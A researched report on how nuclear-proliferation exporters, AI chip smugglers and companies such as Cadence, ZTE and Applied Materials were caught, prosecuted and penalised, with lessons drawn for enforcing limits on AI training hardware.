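Light punishment for this trade was already normal in Germany, and Ricke's study of German court judgments shows why. Albrecht Migule, a businessman from Freiburg, sold Pakistan an entire complex for making uranium hexafluoride, under contracts worth about 15 million marks. His firm sent it in 62 shipments between May 1977 and April 1980. Customs officers cleared the goods as equipment for a chemical factory and even lent Migule a warehouse. He knew he needed an export license but did not apply for one.

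In June 1980 the American government gave Germany the names of the companies involved. Migule's firm had never applied for a license, so the licensing office had no record of it, and the economics ministry saw no reason to look further. Prosecutors heard about the case only after a magazine wrote about it in the summer of 1981. In March 1985 a court gave Migule a suspended sentence of eight months and made him pay 30,000 marks. The law allowed at most three years. Mebus, who had managed the projects for Migule, was never charged.

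Other exporters broke no law. Until the early 1990s, German exporters generally needed a license only for goods on an official list. In 1979 a firm run by Ernst Piffl needed no German license to arrange the shipment of 31 power supply units, of a kind used in enrichment plants, from Britain to Pakistan.

Lerch first stood trial in this period. He and a colleague, Otto Heilingbrunner, were managers at Leybold-Heraeus, which made vacuum pumps for Urenco's Dutch plant. Investigators suspected them of arranging for enrichment equipment to be built in Switzerland and sent through France to Pakistan. Switzerland refused legal assistance on the export charge, so German prosecutors instead charged the two men under an unfair competition law with taking technical documents to Switzerland. A Cologne court acquitted both in 1992 for lack of proof. By 1999 Lerch was working on the Libyan order.

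In 1990, a court sentenced Rudolf Ortmayer, a manager at a nuclear technology firm near Hanau, to five years in prison for selling Pakistan tritium and for other exports. Tritium is a form of hydrogen that can make a nuclear bomb more powerful. Ortmayer and two partners obtained a license to export it to Hong Kong, supposedly for luminous paint. They then swapped the shipping papers, sending empty tanks labeled as full to Hong Kong and flying the full tanks, labeled as empty, to Karachi. The firm's doctor reported Ortmayer to the authorities. The judges left out 23 earlier shipments of an alloy for nuclear fuel rods because it was uncertain whether ministers had lawfully changed the export list by circulating papers and treating silence as consent.

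Scandals over Hanau's nuclear firms and a poison gas factory that a German businessman built in Libya finally led Germany to reform its export controls. It began to require licenses for some unlisted goods, depending on their use, and raised the maximum sentence for export crimes to five years in ordinary cases and fifteen in serious ones. In 1992 it also let customs investigators tap the phones of people suspected of planning serious export crimes. The next year, investigators used a wiretap to catch Piffl trying to export centrifuge parts as "ballpoint pen casings". In July 1998, after Pakistan had tested its first nuclear weapons, a court sentenced him to three years and nine months in prison.

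In November 2005 a Munich court gave another exporter to Pakistan seven years and three months in prison, which Ricke describes as the longest sentence a German court had ever passed for a proliferation offense. The exporter's equipment was worth around €400,000, according to Dawn, a small fraction of the value of Migule's factory. Changes in German law and attitudes explain the difference between the two sentences more than the gravity of the crimes does.

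### Why the later sentences were still light

Better laws in one country did little when the supply chain ran through a dozen others. Switzerland allowed a manufacturer to export parts needed for enrichment because its rules banned only complete centrifuges (Wagner 2025, *3 Lessons From Switzerland’s Weak Punishment of Nuclear Smugglers*). A ban on complete AI servers that did not cover their components would leave the same gap.

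No court could try the whole scheme, either. Lerch was a German engineer working on equipment in South Africa for a buyer in Libya, and his prosecutors sent 15 requests for help to foreign governments. Only Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Malaysia responded properly. A prosecutor told the consulate that South Africa's refusal did the most damage, because so much of the evidence was thought to be there. South African prosecutors got help with their own case and publicly thanked six foreign governments for it, but Germany was not one of them.

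Witnesses were just as hard to bring together. Arms Control Today names Tahir and Wisser as potential witnesses against Lerch. In October 2008, Tahir was under police watch in Malaysia, which had indicated he could not leave for the time being, and Wisser was serving his sentence at home in South Africa. Wisser had promised to cooperate with investigators, but that did not let a German court compel him to appear.

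Faced with these difficulties, prosecutors settled for plea deals. Long investigations made the deals more lenient, because time in pretrial custody counted towards the sentence and, in Lerch's case, the delay itself reduced it further. Swiss prosecutors treated the Tinners' work for the CIA as a reason for leniency, but the judges concluded that the family had cooperated mainly for money and to escape punishment. The judges still approved the deal, because the Swiss government had destroyed much of the evidence and a full trial might have collapsed.

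Some people in the network were locked up for years, but the punishments bore little relation to responsibility. Tahir, whom no court convicted, and Urs Tinner, who had helped the CIA, were held longest. Urs spent more than four years in custody, longer than Piffl's whole sentence, while his father, who had brought him into the business, spent five months. Khan never faced a court because Pakistan protected him.

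### What the investigations achieved

The network broke up after it was exposed, mainly because of intelligence work and the seizure at sea. The trials came afterwards, so the breakup is not strong evidence for the value of prosecution. An earlier German case is better evidence. In April 1993, investigators searched the firms that Mebus had founded. The firms' business with Pakistan stopped at once, and they later dissolved. Mebus had died a few months before the search, and his son-in-law, who had sent Pakistan more than 9,500 ring magnets for centrifuges, received a suspended sentence four years after it.

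Prosecutors also recovered some of the profits, but not consistently. Lerch and Wisser lost millions of euros, while the Tinners paid only costs and relatively small fines. The Swiss judges had evidence that the family had received 25.6 million francs, almost all of it from Tahir, but could not find out where the money had gone.

Several countries on the supply route also passed stricter laws. Pakistan passed an export control act in 2004, the United Arab Emirates in 2007, and Malaysia adopted a general law on strategic trade in 2010. The network's exposure was one reason for these laws, and UN Resolution 1540, which required all three countries to have such controls, was another. Under these laws, a broker in Tahir's position could face charges that were hard to bring in 2004.

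None of this could recover the information the network had already sold. The IAEA found that many of the network's designs, including some for nuclear weapons, existed as electronic files that were easy to copy. Prosecutors who charge someone with stealing a prohibited AI model would face the same problem, because a conviction does not delete copies that have already been made.

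## How have AI chip smugglers been caught and punished?

American agents have caught accused chip smugglers through tips, shipping records, phone messages, security footage and associates who agreed to talk. Punishment has come more slowly and has so far been light. Several defendants have pleaded guilty, and in June 2026 a California court sentenced one smuggler to a year and a day in prison.

The American cases all rest on a rule that, since October 2022, has required exporters to get a license to send the most powerful AI chips to China, including Hong Kong. The Commerce Department tightened the rule in 2023. It now covers any chip with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more, and chips scoring 1,600 or more if their performance is high enough for their size, according to *Criminal Complaint*, a Commerce agent's sworn statement (Fox, 2025). The score is the number of operations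 a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the 4,800 threshold. The newer H100 scores about three times as much.

Exporters must also file a truthful electronic description of any shipment worth $2,500 or more. A smuggler who describes a server as an "adapter" therefore commits a second crime and leaves a record of it.

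### The main cases

| Court | Accused | Charge | Value of goods | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston (Operation Gatekeeper) | Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global | Smuggling and unlawful export activities | At least $160 million | Guilty pleas, October 2025 |
| Houston (Operation Gatekeeper) | Benlin Yuan | Conspiracy to break export controls | Part of the same investigation | Pleaded not guilty; trial postponed in June 2026 |
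| Houston (Operation Gatekeeper) | Fanyue Gong | Conspiracy to smuggle | Part of the same investigation | Pleaded not guilty; trial postponed in June 2026 |
| Tampa | Four people | Export control and smuggling offenses | $3.89 million in payments | Arrested November 2025 |
| New York (Supermicro) | Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun | Four counts, including export control and smuggling conspiracies | About $2.5 billion | Guilty plea, October 2026 |
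| New York (Supermicro) | Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw | Conspiracy to divert servers | Same scheme | Pleaded not guilty |
| New York (Supermicro) | Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang | Conspiracy to divert servers | Same scheme | Fugitive |
| New York (Thailand route) | Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly, Tommy Shad English | Conspiracy to smuggle and break export controls | Millions of dollars sought | Charged March 2026 |
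| Los Angeles | Greg Lui | Three counts, including export control conspiracy | Over $300 million | Arrested October 2026 |
| Central District of California | A Chinese national | Conspiracy to export AI chips | Not stated | A year and a day in prison, June 2026 |
| Singapore | Three men | Fraud | About $390 million | Charged February 2025 |

Hsu, Hao Global, Sun and the defendant sentenced in California have been convicted. Prosecutors' claims about everyone else in the table are still allegations.

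### Operation Gatekeeper

Prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper on December 8, 2025. By then, Hsu, a businessman from the Houston suburbs, had pleaded guilty. He and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They falsified the shipping papers, and Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China.

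The investigation advanced quickly once a logistics company agreed to talk to agents. Around May 10, 2025, its representative told them that 14 pallets were in a New Jersey warehouse and another 26 were on the way. The company had been handling freight for a Chinese firm whose orders listed the weight and size of each load but, unusually, not its contents. The representative gave agents delivery orders and photographs of opened boxes of Nvidia hardware, according to a second agent's sworn statement, *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025). Two days later, agents visited the warehouse, one of them undercover, and saw workers covering Nvidia's labels with labels for "Sandkyan", a company that apparently did not exist.

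The export control bureau, BIS, then detained the goods and moved them to a government-controlled site. The intended recipient thought the undercover agent had stolen them. One of the alleged conspirators offered $1 million to get the chips back if inspectors could look at them first. Six inspectors came about two weeks later, and at least four worked for Yuan, a Canadian who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing technology company.

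Fox alleges that Yuan agreed to make sure the inspectors did not say the goods were going to China. Yuan also allegedly joined discussions about a false story to persuade BIS to release the goods. One of his employees, who had agreed to help investigators, said Yuan gave an order not to put fake labels on a separate batch of chips because the labels might look suspicious. If a jury believes the employee, the order is good evidence that Yuan knew the shipment was illegal.

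The case against Gong, the owner of a technology company in Brooklyn, relies partly on a worker who changed labels for him four or five times. Agents arrested the worker in May 2025 for entering the country unlawfully. Gong never explained what the job was for, but the worker had watched videos on Chinese platforms about the export ban and suspected that "it was not a good thing". Prosecutors still have to prove what Gong knew, and the instructions he gave matter more for that than the worker's suspicion.

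Yuan and Gong have pleaded not guilty, The Wire China reports. The two agents' statements only had to show probable cause for an arrest, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

### Dummy servers in the Supermicro case

The case over Supermicro's servers is the largest by value, and much of the evidence concerns attempts to fool inspectors. Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023, with Sun, a contractor for the company, as its broker and "fixer". In August 2025, Supermicro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, prosecutors allege the inspectors were looking at nonworking dummies because the real machines had already gone to China.

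A Commerce Department inspection followed in December. According to the indictment, as described in eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*, security cameras the day before recorded Sun and others loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them between genuine boxes and dummies. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered the officer's questions.

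None of this has an obvious innocent explanation. The episode also matters for agreements to limit AI, because most plans for verifying them involve counting chips, and an inspector who counts machines without switching them on cannot tell a real server from a fake one with the right label.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to smuggle goods and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. EconoTimes reports that he is under home detention in New York and that the court will sentence him on September 8, 2027. Liaw, the Supermicro cofounder, is due in court four months earlier, so the judge may know how useful Sun's cooperation was before sentencing him. Chang, a former manager in the company's Taiwan office, lives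 in Taiwan, out of reach of the American court.

### Front companies and transit countries

The Florida case is much smaller. On November 19, 2025, agents arrested two of the accused in Florida, one in Alabama and one in California, according to *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), a Justice Department announcement republished by MCAC, a Maryland state body. According to Fortune (2025), prosecutors allege that the chips traveled from Alabama through Malaysia and Thailand, and that China's military wanted them for designing and testing weapons.

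The buyer on paper was Janford Realtor, a fake Tampa realty company that had never completed a property deal. It received $3.89 million by wire from China, according to *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026). The group allegedly exported 400 A100 chips before agents stopped a shipment of 50 H200s.

In the Thailand case, the accused may never have obtained a chip. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* quotes Nvidia as saying that the would-be smugglers "did not receive GPUs from us" because they failed its checks. Prosecutors can still bring the case because the charge is conspiracy, which covers the plan as well as the shipment. It is less clear that the case supports Nvidia's claim that its checks are working well, because Hsu obtained Nvidia chips worth many times more, though through other suppliers.

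Lui ran a California company called Earthmade Computer, which prosecutors say sent servers to China without licenses. An FBI official quoted by the Justice Department said Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026) dates the alleged shipments to 2023 and 2024. If those dates are right, the arrest came nearly two years after the last shipment, which left plenty of time to train models on the servers.

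Seized phones can also provide evidence. In August 2025, agents arrested two Chinese nationals near Los Angeles over chips worth tens of millions of dollars. The evidence includes messages from phones that agents had seized, according to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Complaint Alleging they Illegally Shipped to China*. Smugglers have to tell suppliers, shippers and one another where goods are going, and they often do so in writing. However, EconoTimes reports that a judge has excluded key evidence in one of five American chip cases.

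Shipping through Southeast Asia helped smugglers because American law did not then require a license to export the chips there. A shipment labeled for Malaysia or Singapore could leave Los Angeles with papers that looked valid, and prosecutors had to prove that the exporter already intended it for China. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licenses unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Exporting chips to one of these countries without a required license would then be an offense regardless of where they went next.

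### Singapore and Taiwan

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its prosecutors turned to fraud law. On February 27, 2025, they charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The police had acted on an anonymous tip. Singapore's law minister said the servers came from Dell and Supermicro, were then sent to Malaysia, and might contain Nvidia chips. The transactions totaled about $390 million.

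This kind of fraud carries a maximum sentence of 20 years, the same as an American export control violation. Prosecutors don't have to show that sending a chip to China is illegal in Singapore, only that the accused deceived the seller. But the charge fails if the seller never asked where the chips were going, or knew and sold them anyway.

Taiwan has also begun to prosecute chip smuggling cases. On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China, according to EconoTimes. Taiwanese prosecutors have also detained an Nvidia employee in a chip smuggling investigation, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

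### What sentences have courts imposed?

The California defendant was sentenced on June 12, 2026, for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The extra day benefits the defendant because federal prisoners can earn time off for good behavior, up to 54 days per year, only if their sentence is longer than a year. This sentence could therefore end after about ten months.

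If the conviction was under the main export control statute, which allows up to 20 years, the sentence was about 5 percent of the maximum. In January, a Chinese national living in Southern California had pleaded guilty in Los Angeles to conspiring to export chips worth "tens of millions of dollars" (Clough (2026), in *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*). If this was the same defendant, as seems likely, the sentence was at most one day for every $55,000 worth of chips. The defendant's profit may have been a small fraction of the chips' value.

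Hsu faces up to ten years in prison for smuggling and five for the export violations. He agreed to cooperate and could get a lower sentence in return, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. The court set his sentencing for February 18, 2026 and let him stay free on bond. His company, Hao Global, could have to pay twice what it gained from the crime. That may be the more serious threat to a business, but only if it still has the money. Dennis reports that the local US attorney described Hao Global as a shell with "virtually no assets or resources".

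One sentencing is too little evidence to show what courts will do in the larger cases. But as in the Khan prosecutions, prosecutors offer leniency in exchange for information, so a defendant who knows a lot about the network has more to offer than one who only changed the labels.

### How much of the smuggling have prosecutors reached?

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

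The prosecutions give values in dollars, so a comparison needs a price. At MIRI's price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, one chip costs about $31,000. For the Supermicro case, the cautious figure is the $510 million worth of servers with restricted chips that allegedly went on to China, according to Dennis, not the full $2.5 billion. Adding the sums in the Hsu and Lui cases gives:

$510 million + $160 million + $300 million = $970 million

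$970 million ÷ $31,000 ≈ 31,000 chips

These cases cover roughly 2023 to 2025. If smugglers moved 140,000 chips a year (the middle estimate) for two of those years, the cases account for about 11 percent of the total. At 300,000 a year, they account for about 5 percent. If all $2.5 billion in Supermicro servers reached China, the cases would cover about 95,000 chips, or about a third of the total at the middle estimate.

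All these shares are probably too high, because a server's price includes much besides the chips, and newer chips cost more than an H100. But the think tank's lowest figure, 10,000 chips a year, now looks implausible, because the three cases alone would exceed two years of smuggling at that rate.

Charging someone also does not recover the chips. In Operation Gatekeeper, the government seized over $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash. Even if that were all hardware, it would be about 1,600 chips, well under 1 percent of the middle estimate for two years of smuggling. The 31,000 chips in the three cases would be more than enough for a training run that MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit.

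BIS, the agency responsible for catching smugglers, is small. Its fiscal 2025 budget, which covered both licensing and enforcement for every kind of controlled good, was about $191 million, less than the value of the servers that Lui alone is accused of smuggling. Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for 2026. As late as 2024, a single BIS export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia, where most of these shipments allegedly passed through. Other agencies help, including the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations, but checking a warehouse in Malaysia is mainly BIS's job. More staff would probably produce more cases, and the evidence in Gatekeeper suggests that many of them would not be hard to prove.

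### Washington allows the same chips

Hours after prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper, President Trump said on social media that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to vetted customers in China. The government planned to take 25 percent of the revenue. Many of the chips in the smuggling case were H200s, which prosecutors had just called, in effect, a threat to national security, and defense lawyers made use of the contradiction.

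Lawyers for one of the two Houston defendants argued that records of Trump's discussions with Nvidia and China might help prove their client innocent. In early June 2026, Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over internal White House material; he had indicated that he would dismiss the case if they didn't (Bloomberg Tax, *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial*, 2026). He reasoned that the president and the Justice Department together form the branch of government that prosecutes. The department replied that the communications were privileged. On June 15, the day the trial was due to start, Hoyt withdrew the demand and delayed the trial (Bloomberg Law, *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records*, 2026).

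The prosecutors' main answer is that nobody had a license to send these chips to China during the alleged scheme in 2025, and a later change of policy does not make the earlier exports legal. Trump announced the new policy in December, so the defendants could hardly have relied on it in May. American precedent supports the prosecutors. In United States v. Curtiss-Wright (1936), the Supreme Court allowed the prosecution of an arms company for breaking an embargo that the president had since lifted. Trump's decision also covered only vetted customers, and smugglers hide the customer to prevent vetting.

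The reversal probably does not give the defendants a legal excuse, but it can hurt the prosecution. Jurors may hesitate to convict someone for selling chips that the government now lets companies sell in exchange for a share of the revenue, and a judge may see the offense as less serious. Aaron Zelinsky, a former national security prosecutor, told Bloomberg Tax that the government was "sending mixed messages about the importance of these export controls". Liz Cannon, who used to supervise export control cases at the Justice Department, suggested that prosecutors might have to call a licensing officer to testify that Trump's comments had not changed the rules in force at the time.

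An AI agreement would have the same problem if governments were willing to bargain over its limits. A smuggler who expects the ban to end soon has less reason to fear a long sentence. Prosecutors usually need a year or more to bring a case to trial, and much can change in that time, as the Houston trial shows.

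## How are companies punished, and what do their guilty pleas achieve?

American authorities punish companies for export violations mainly with fines, audits and the threat of a supply ban. Since 2017, Cadence Design Systems, ZTE and Applied Materials have agreed to pay a total of about $2.3 billion over sales to China and Iran. The authorities did not announce charges against the employees behind the sales in any of the three cases. ZTE showed the clearest change in behavior, which followed a ban on buying American parts rather than a fine.

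### How a company becomes guilty

Since the Supreme Court's decision in New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States (1909), American courts have treated an employee's crime as the company's if the employee committed it within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The employee doesn't have to be senior, and courts have convicted companies whose staff were disobeying instructions.

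A later ruling held ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, responsible for the conduct of a subsidiary's employee. Jianjun Yu ran a laboratory in New Jersey for the subsidiary. Prosecutors accused him of bringing in Chinese scientists on visas for research at Georgia Tech, a university in Atlanta, when they really worked in his laboratory. ZTE argued that a parent company is not responsible for its subsidiaries. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2022) rejected that argument because Yu had acted within the scope of his job and ZTE controlled the subsidiary. ZTE had also promised in an earlier plea agreement that its subsidiaries would commit no felonies. Because this was a probation hearing, the government did not need proof beyond reasonable doubt.

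### Pleas, deferred prosecutions and civil settlements

Companies rarely go to trial. In a guilty plea, the company admits a crime and a judge convicts and sentences it, often to a fine and probation. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file charges but drop them if the company meets set conditions, usually over about three years. The company normally admits the facts and pays a penalty but avoids a conviction, which could make it lose government contracts.

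A civil settlement is an agreement with an agency such as BIS and involves no criminal charge. BIS can fine the company, order audits and take away its right to export without having to prove that the company knew it was breaking the law. Prosecutors and BIS often settle with a company on the same day, as they did with Cadence.

| | Cadence | ZTE | Applied Materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | Chip design tools | Telecommunications equipment with American parts | Chipmaking machines |
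| End user | Chinese military university | Iranian telecommunications customers | SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker |
| Outcome | Plea agreement and civil settlement, 2025 | Guilty plea and civil settlements, 2017; supply ban and new settlement, 2018 | Civil settlement, 2026 |
| Total sum | $140.6 million | $1.89 billion, plus $400 million in escrow | $252.5 million |
| Supervision | Three years' probation, annual reports, two audits | Five years' probation with an independent monitor; compliance team for ten years | Two internal audits; suspended three-year export ban |
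| Individuals charged over the exports | None announced | None announced | None announced |

### Cadence and the military university

Cadence, a California company, makes software and hardware for designing chips. In February 2015 the Commerce Department added China's National University of Defense Technology to the Entity List, which names organizations that exporters need a license to supply. The university, which answers to China's military leadership, had used American parts in supercomputers thought to simulate nuclear explosions.

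Cadence's export control officer told staff about the listing the same day, but employees in China kept supplying the university under the alias Central South CAD Center until September 2020. They installed hardware on the university's campus, according to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. In May 2015, the head of sales in China told colleagues to write the university's name only in Chinese characters because the subject was "too sensitive".

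Some of these employees hid the real buyer from the company's compliance staff. Cadence was still liable because the employees were doing their jobs and the sales brought in revenue. The Justice Department's *Plea Agreement* (2025) describes four employees without naming them. Three lived in China and the fourth, a vice president at a Singapore subsidiary, lived elsewhere in Asia. The account executive for the university kept working for Cadence until September 2024, four years after the company had dropped the customer.

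### ZTE breaks its promise

ZTE's senior managers approved its scheme to send American goods to Iran without licenses. The company sent about $32 million worth between 2010 and 2016, according to the Justice Department's *ZTE Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $430.4 Million*. Four managers signed a memo proposing "isolation companies" to hide ZTE's role. During the investigation, about 13 employees removed records of the sales from the company's databases, and a system deleted those employees' emails every night.

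In March 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and making a false statement. It paid $892 million to three government departments and accepted a court-appointed monitor. BIS suspended a further $300 million penalty and a seven-year ban on buying American goods, on condition that ZTE committed no new violations.

ZTE had told the government that it had disciplined, or would discipline, 39 employees and officials. When BIS asked for evidence in February 2018, ZTE admitted that it had not sent the promised letters of reprimand, and all but one of those employees had received their 2016 bonuses. BIS imposed the ban in April. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*, an official reasoned that if $892 million had not made ZTE tell the truth, another $300 million was unlikely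 to reform it. ZTE replied that it would have been irrational to risk destroying the company to avoid sending some letters. The official answered that ZTE had taken irrational risks throughout the investigation.

The ban covered even off-the-shelf components and threatened to put ZTE out of business, according to *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018), a law firm's client alert. In May President Trump said he was working with China's president to get ZTE back into business. The company agreed in June to replace its entire management team and accept compliance specialists for ten years. The Commerce Department (2018) announced that BIS lifted the ban in July, after ZTE paid $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow.

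### Applied Materials and the Korean detour

Applied Materials, also from California, makes ion implanters, which chip factories need to make integrated circuits. On September 25, 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told the company that it needed a license to send such equipment to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Applied had already planned to move some of the assembly to South Korea. The day after BIS's notice, a manager told employees to go into "hyper drive" on Korea, according to the bureau's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026).

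The company partly built the machines in Massachusetts, finished them in Korea and sent them on to SMIC without a license. It did this 54 times and attempted it twice more. Its trade specialists had concluded that the machines were no longer American because the Korean work had "substantially transformed" them. That test comes from customs law and does not appear in the export rules.

BIS accepted that this was a misunderstanding, as did Applied Materials (2026). The evidence is mixed. Applied requested more than 100 licenses for SMIC between 2020 and 2022, which a company trying to evade the rules would have little reason to do. But it used the Korean process only for SMIC and kept shipping to everyone else from Massachusetts. An honest mistake about the law would be a defense to a criminal charge, but not to a civil one. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reported that the Justice Department closed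 its investigation without taking action. BIS said only that the compliance staff and senior executives responsible no longer worked for the company.

### How the sums are set

For the conspiracy in the Cadence case, the maximum criminal fine is $500,000 or twice the gross gain, whichever is greater. Prosecutors and the company agreed that the gain was $45.3 million, based on the revenue from the tools and the market value of anything supplied without payment. Cadence received a 20 percent discount for cooperating and improving its controls, and also had to forfeit the gain itself:

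maximum fine = 2 × $45.3 million = $90.6 million

agreed fine = 80% × $90.6 million = $72.5 million

criminal total = $72.5 million + $45.3 million = $117.8 million

BIS imposed a separate civil penalty of $95.3 million, but each agency gave credit for payments to the other. The net total was $140.6 million, according to Duffy, Lenzner and colleagues in *DOJ and BIS Flex Enforcement Priorities*. Subtracting the forfeiture leaves $95.3 million, the same amount as the civil penalty. The criminal case therefore added a conviction and forfeiture of the gain, but the criminal fine did not increase the total.

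ZTE's criminal fine of $287 million was exactly twice its forfeiture of $143.5 million, which fits the same formula with no discount.

Civil penalties depend on the value of the goods, not the violator's gain. The maximum for each violation is the greater of twice the transaction's value or a fixed sum of about $300,000, which rises with inflation. Applied's 56 violations involved equipment worth $126,250,150, and it paid twice that, $252,500,300. Under the fixed sum, the maximum for all 56 would have been about $17 million before inflation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) calls this the bureau's second-highest penalty. The highest was $300 million from the disk drive maker Seagate in 2023, according to Manufacturing Dive, but that ranking leaves out the $1 billion from ZTE.

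These formulas would work badly for a prohibited training run. A laboratory that trains a forbidden model but hasn't yet sold access to it may have no gain to double. Under the conspiracy formula, its maximum fine could then be $500,000, less than 1 percent of the price of the 2,000 chips in the earlier example.

### Are fines a cost of doing business?

Applied's penalty was about 1 percent of its $25.8 billion revenue in fiscal 2022. Critics of corporate fines argue that companies can treat such sums as an expense, especially because shareholders pay them and the managers responsible often don't.

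Revenue is not the best comparison, however, because a company deciding whether to break the law would weigh the penalty against the profit from those particular sales. Applied's operating profit was about 30 percent of revenue that year. If the illegal shipments were equally profitable, a company that cared only about money would gain by breaking the rule if:

chance of being caught × 200% of the value < 30% of the value

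The break-even chance is 15 percent, low enough for the fine to deter a company that expects regular audits, but perhaps not one that expects none.

Illegal sales can be worth more than the penalty if they help to keep a customer. Applied estimated that losing all of SMIC's business would cost it more than $1 billion a year. At the same profit margin, that business would bring in about $300 million a year in profit, more than the entire penalty. BIS did not accuse Applied of reasoning this way, but Applied's internal messages show that it feared losing SMIC to foreign competitors. A fine is even less of a deterrent to a shell company such as Hao Global, which has almost no money to pay it.

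The argument for settlements is that they impose compliance duties. Companies have to check their customers and report new violations, and some must let outsiders inspect their records. Such checks had mixed results at Cadence. An internal review led it to stop dealing with Phytium, a Chinese chip designer linked to the university, in March 2021, a month before the government listed that company. But five months earlier, Cadence had let the university's front company transfer its contracts to Phytium, even though it knew by then that earlier exports had gone to the university.

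ZTE is the best test, because it faced both a record fine and a supply ban. It lied to the government after agreeing to the fine, but after the ban it replaced its managers and, for a time, cooperated better with the monitor. The Texas judge found in 2022 that ZTE had made progress on export compliance, which had been "effectively nonexistent" when it was first sentenced, but added that the company had changed only after "getting caught again". The alleged visa fraud ran from 2014 to 2018, so it is weak evidence about the new managers. The judge imposed no further punishment and let the probation end, Fox Business reported. But Marco Rubio, then a senator, told the Commerce and Justice Departments that new evidence of "noncompliance" had emerged during the probation (Rubio, 2022).

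A supply ban is therefore probably a stronger deterrent than a fine, but governments may be reluctant to use it. The ban on ZTE lasted about three months. A similar ban on Applied Materials would damage an American industry that export controls are partly meant to protect.

### Rewards for confessing and naming names

The Justice Department also encourages companies to report their own crimes. Under the 2024 version of its policy for national security cases, a company that disclosed a crime voluntarily, cooperated fully and fixed the problem could normally expect to avoid prosecution and a fine, though it had to give up its gains. Aggravating factors, such as the knowing involvement of senior managers, could remove that benefit. BIS's guidelines offer a similar incentive. Even in a serious case, the starting penalty is no more than half the maximum if the company came forward.

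Cadence did not disclose its crime. If it had, and had received the full benefit, it might have paid only the $45.3 million forfeiture in the criminal case instead of $117.8 million. Counting only those sums, a company would save money on average by staying silent if it thought the chance of being caught was below 38 percent (45.3 ÷ 117.8). Disclosure policy therefore depends on detection, and BIS has few people to detect violations.

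The German technology company Bosch recently became the first company to avoid prosecution under a new Justice Department policy. Bosch cooperated and agreed to pay $36 million over exports to the Chinese technology company Huawei, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*.

To earn credit for cooperating, a company must usually help to identify the people responsible. Cadence's discount was worth $18 million, and would have been larger if the company had volunteered relevant messages and arranged interviews with certain employees in China. Its plea agreement requires it to disclose what it knows about its staff, identify witnesses and try to make them available. Deliberately giving false information about who was to blame would breach the agreement. The agreement protects the company, but not its employees, from further charges over the same conduct.

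At the end of Cadence's probation, its chief executive or another senior officer must also certify to the government that the company has met its compliance duties. Anyone who knowingly signs a false certificate could be prosecuted personally. That risk may motivate managers more than a fine that shareholders pay.

It is less certain that naming people leads to prosecutions. Chinese law restricts what companies may hand over to foreign investigators, and employees in China are hard to arrest. Managers also have a reason to blame their juniors, and prosecutors cannot rely on a company's account of its own staff, as ZTE's false claims about disciplining employees show. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors charged individuals but not the company.

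### Huawei goes to trial

Huawei fought its case instead of settling. On November 24, 2026, after a three-month trial in New York, a jury convicted it and three subsidiaries of violating sanctions on Iran, lying to banks, laundering money and stealing trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026).

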